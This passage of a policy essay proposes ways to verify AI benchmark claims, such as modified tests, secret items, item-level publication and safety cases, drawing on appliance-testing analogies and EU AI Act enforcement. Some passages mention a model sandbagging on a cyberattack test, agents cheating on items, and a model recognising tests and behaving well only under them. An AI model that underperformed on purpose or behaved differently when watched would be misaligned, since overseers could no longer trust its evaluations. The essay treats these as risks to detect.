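### A modified test with a stated tolerance

The most promising remedy to copy is the modified test, because testers can write new items without the developer's help. Suppose that a model answers 85% of 1,000 published items correctly and 78% of 1,000 newly written ones. With independent items, the standard error of the difference is

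√(0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 1.7 percentage points

The 95% range for the gap is therefore 7 ± 3.4 points, or 3.6 to 10.4. If the two sets were equally hard, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 20,000 tests. But several conditions must hold before the seven points count as test-only gain:

- **The new items are no harder.** Older models, trained before anyone published the first set, should score about the same on both.
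- **The answer key is right.** If 5% of the new items have wrong answers in the key, a model that deserves 85% will score about 81%.
- **The items are independent.** Related items, like DROP's questions about a shared passage, would widen the range.
- **The test conditions are the same.** The scaffold, time limit, number of attempts and grading must not change.
- **The new items test the same skill.** Otherwise the drop may show a real weakness that has nothing to do with fitting.

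Suppose an older model scores 70% on the published items and 67% on the new ones. Its three-point drop suggests that the new items are slightly harder, which leaves four points of the gap unexplained. The estimate also becomes less certain because it now depends on four scores. The table shows how much the conclusion depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Estimated test-only gain | 95% range |
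|---|---|---|
| Both sets are equally hard | 7 points | 3.6 to 10.4 |
| Equally hard, but related items triple the standard error | 7 points | −3.2 to 17.2 |
| Older model loses 3 points, and the models' errors are unrelated | 4 points | −1.3 to 9.3 |
| Older model loses 3 points, and the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 4 points | 0.2 to 7.8 |

Subtracting the full three points may also understate the developer's test-only gain. A slight increase in difficulty lowers a model's score more when it is near 70% than when it is near 85%. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often use for such comparisons, the older model's loss corresponds to a drop of only about 1.9 points from 85%. That would leave about five points of test-only gain instead of four. Statistical models that estimate the difficulty of individual items would make this adjustment less crude, and NIST has demonstrated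 the approach with results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks.

A regulator would have to state the tolerance in advance. It might allow 3.4 points for chance and two for imperfect matching, a total of 5.4. The model in the example would fail. But a model with a true test-only gain of three points would exceed the limit only about 8% of the time, so developers could use up this tolerance just as appliance manufacturers have used up theirs. With 5,000 items in each set, the allowance for chance would shrink to 1.5 points, but the allowance for matching would stay at two.

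A failed modified test also doesn't show why the original and modified scores differ. Accidental contamination and deliberate training on the test can produce the same seven-point gap. A sensible first response would be to require the developer to report both scores, and to penalize it only if an investigation finds that it misled people.

One objection is that more realistic tests may not be repeatable, as happened with tests of dusty vacuum cleaners. An AI agent's result can depend on a website that changes overnight, or on a human judge's opinion. Part of this problem is easier to solve for AI than for appliances, because testers can run the same model many times in parallel. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 25 independent runs has a standard error of 2 points. Repetition doesn't help if the test environment has changed, so testers would still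 need a frozen copy of it for comparisons and a separate check under current conditions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests that evaluators always grade models' answers in the same way, but that they may tailor the prompts when they want each model's best performance. They should record every change to the prompts and its effect, because otherwise nobody can tell whether one model was better or its testers tried harder.

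### Testing the product as sold

An authority can buy a refrigerator in a shop and test it. The nearest AI equivalent is to test a model through an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. If the public version scored 78% on the same items and with the same settings for which the developer had reported 85%, the tester would have good reason to suspect that the developer had used a golden sample. The check is simpler for a model that anyone can download, because the tester can compare the public file with the one the developer tested.

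The code requires tests to match the expected context of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools, and requires developers to describe the versions they release. But a single model can power a chatbot, a programming agent and hundreds of other companies' products, so no single test setting represents them all. A buyer needs the score for the product they intend to use.

Safety tests need a second setting, because finding out what a criminal could do with a model means trying hard to draw out its abilities, often with its safeguards removed. The code requires developers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' practices with this requirement. The methods it recorded included flexible limits on how much text a model could produce in cyber tests, and results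 that counted the best of five attempts. Both methods make a misleadingly low score less likely, although they don't reflect what an ordinary customer gets.

Testing the product as sold also means testing it again when it changes. Under the code, a developer must update its risk report if a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules are stricter than refrigerators need, but the developer largely decides which changes are "material". That decision would be easier to check if an outsider ran a short, fixed test after every update.

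### Outside testers and their pay

The code requires developers to have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model counts as similarly safe or the developer searches early and can't find any evaluators. One way to search is to keep a public call open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable comes forward, the developer may proceed but has to account for the extra uncertainty, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the requirement.

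Outside testers are much less useful if they get only a few days with a model or can't see its reasoning. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and testers should get adequate computing power, technical support and, where appropriate, access to the chain of thought. In practice, outside reviewers have had anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 business days.

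After a model's release, the code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission. They also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules or, normally, delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections matter because a tester who publishes an unwelcome result may need the same company's permission to test its next model.

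The code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the developer, but it doesn't say how large a fee creates dependence. A testing firm can afford to lose a developer that provides 2% of its income, but probably not one that provides 60%. Direct payment also lets the developer choose a lenient tester. A regulator could avoid both problems by collecting a fee from all developers and assigning the testers itself. Testing by government bodies such as AISI is another solution, though they need the developer's cooperation if they have no legal right to access a model.

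NIST began offering independent tests of AI models in 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme in which developers can submit models for tests on data the developers can't see. The first tests cover models that process images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warned against assuming that results on so few tasks predict performance elsewhere, and publication of results does not imply government approval. Because participation is voluntary, developers that expect poor results can stay away.

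Secret tests may be unfair to developers. A manufacturer can repeat the official refrigerator test and dispute the authority's measurement, but a developer can't easily dispute its score on questions it has never seen. Answer keys contain mistakes often enough to make this a serious objection. The authority could let an independent expert review disputed questions in confidence, and publish those questions once it retires them.

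AI testing could also borrow a rule from appliance checks, in which a failed unit leads to tests of three more. For AI, the second round could use a fresh set of secret items. If each set has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, both sets will give false alarms in only about 1 in 1,600 cases. Different authors should write the two sets to help keep the errors independent.

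### Publishing results item by item

Brazil's institute discovered the air-conditioner trick because it had published the separate readings behind each rating. The equivalent for AI is a file showing whether the model passed each item and how it reached its answer. Outsiders could use it to find faulty questions, spot copied answers and compare two models on the same items.

The code is more modest and requires developers to give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. The public gets only summaries, and only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

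Five samples can show a reviewer what a test looks like, but they are too few to reliably reveal occasional cheating. If an agent cheated on 10% of the items and the reviewer could always recognise it, five samples would include at least one case 41% of the time. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 samples.

Full publication would reveal the questions and sometimes the answers, so later models could learn them. To reduce this risk, testers could publish each question's number and result immediately but withhold its text until they retire it. Outsiders could then compare models question by question from the start, but would have to wait to judge the quality of the questions.

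### Checking related scores against each other

Inmetro's consistency check relied on a physical rule about air conditioners, and few such rules exist for AI models. A model should do at least as well with ten attempts as with one, and about equally well when only the names in a question change. But a model with excellent mathematics scores may not be excellent at programming.

Statistical patterns in benchmark scores can partly replace physical rules. A study in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores from a diverse set of benchmarks into a simple measure of capability, to help the EU identify models with high-impact capabilities. It uses principal components analysis, which finds what many sets of scores have in common. A regulator could use the same measure to predict a model's score on each benchmark and look for large deviations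 from the prediction.

Such a check might be most useful for dangerous capabilities, where developers have a reason to prefer low scores. Suppose earlier models' scores on a cyberattack test differ from predictions with a standard deviation of four points, and a new model scores 12 points below its prediction. The model may be sandbagging, the testers may have used a poor scaffold, or the developer may have removed cyberattack material from the training data. The regulator could use the gap to decide which test to repeat, but not to determine which explanation was right.

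The check would miss a developer that had tuned its model to every benchmark in the set, because the scores would all rise together. It would also raise false alarms. With 30 benchmarks and a limit of two standard deviations, an ordinary model would trigger one or two by chance.

### Who can enforce any of this?

The EU has the strongest powers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

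The unit that uses these powers had 36 people in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100. A unit of 36 can't repeat every developer's tests, so it has to choose which claims to check.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These could provide evidence that appliance regulators rarely had, because an employee may know that a company trained on a test or chose the best of many variants.

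By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter to European leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argued that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Appliance labels had the same weakness for decades, but any well-equipped laboratory could buy the product and repeat the official test.

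Penalties would be easiest to justify for false statements about how a company ran a test, because records can confirm the number of attempts, the model version and the scaffold. Test-only gains are a weaker basis for fines, since they are estimates with a margin of error and even honest developers can have them. Fining companies for these gains would also discourage them from looking for them.

### Benchmarks inside a safety case

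A better reply to several of these objections is to rely less on any single score. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. The code moves towards this approach by requiring a developer, before release, to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and to describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

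For example, a developer might argue that its chatbot won't enable amateurs to break into hospital networks. It could cite a benchmark on which the model fails at most of the necessary steps, separate tests in which its safeguards block the requests, and records from ordinary use showing that staff detect the attempts that get through. If a modified test revealed that the benchmark score was misleading, the developer would have to show that the other evidence was still sufficient.

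This argument is strong only if its parts can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of three protections has a 10% chance of being much weaker than it appeared in testing. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three occur is 0.1%. But if there is also a 5% chance that the model recognises all three tests and behaves well only in them, the overall chance rises to about 5%. More tests of the same kind would hardly reduce that risk. The developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves under test, such as limits on what it can access or monitoring of what it does in ordinary use.

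Safety cases also have the weakness that two reviewers can read the same argument and disagree, which benchmarks avoid in the same way that energy labels give refrigerators with the same index the same letter. The developer writes the case, knows the evidence best and wants approval. A regulator could counter the developer's advantage by having a second team, with the same access to the records, argue that the model is unsafe, and by requiring the developer to state before testing which results would make it withdraw its claim.
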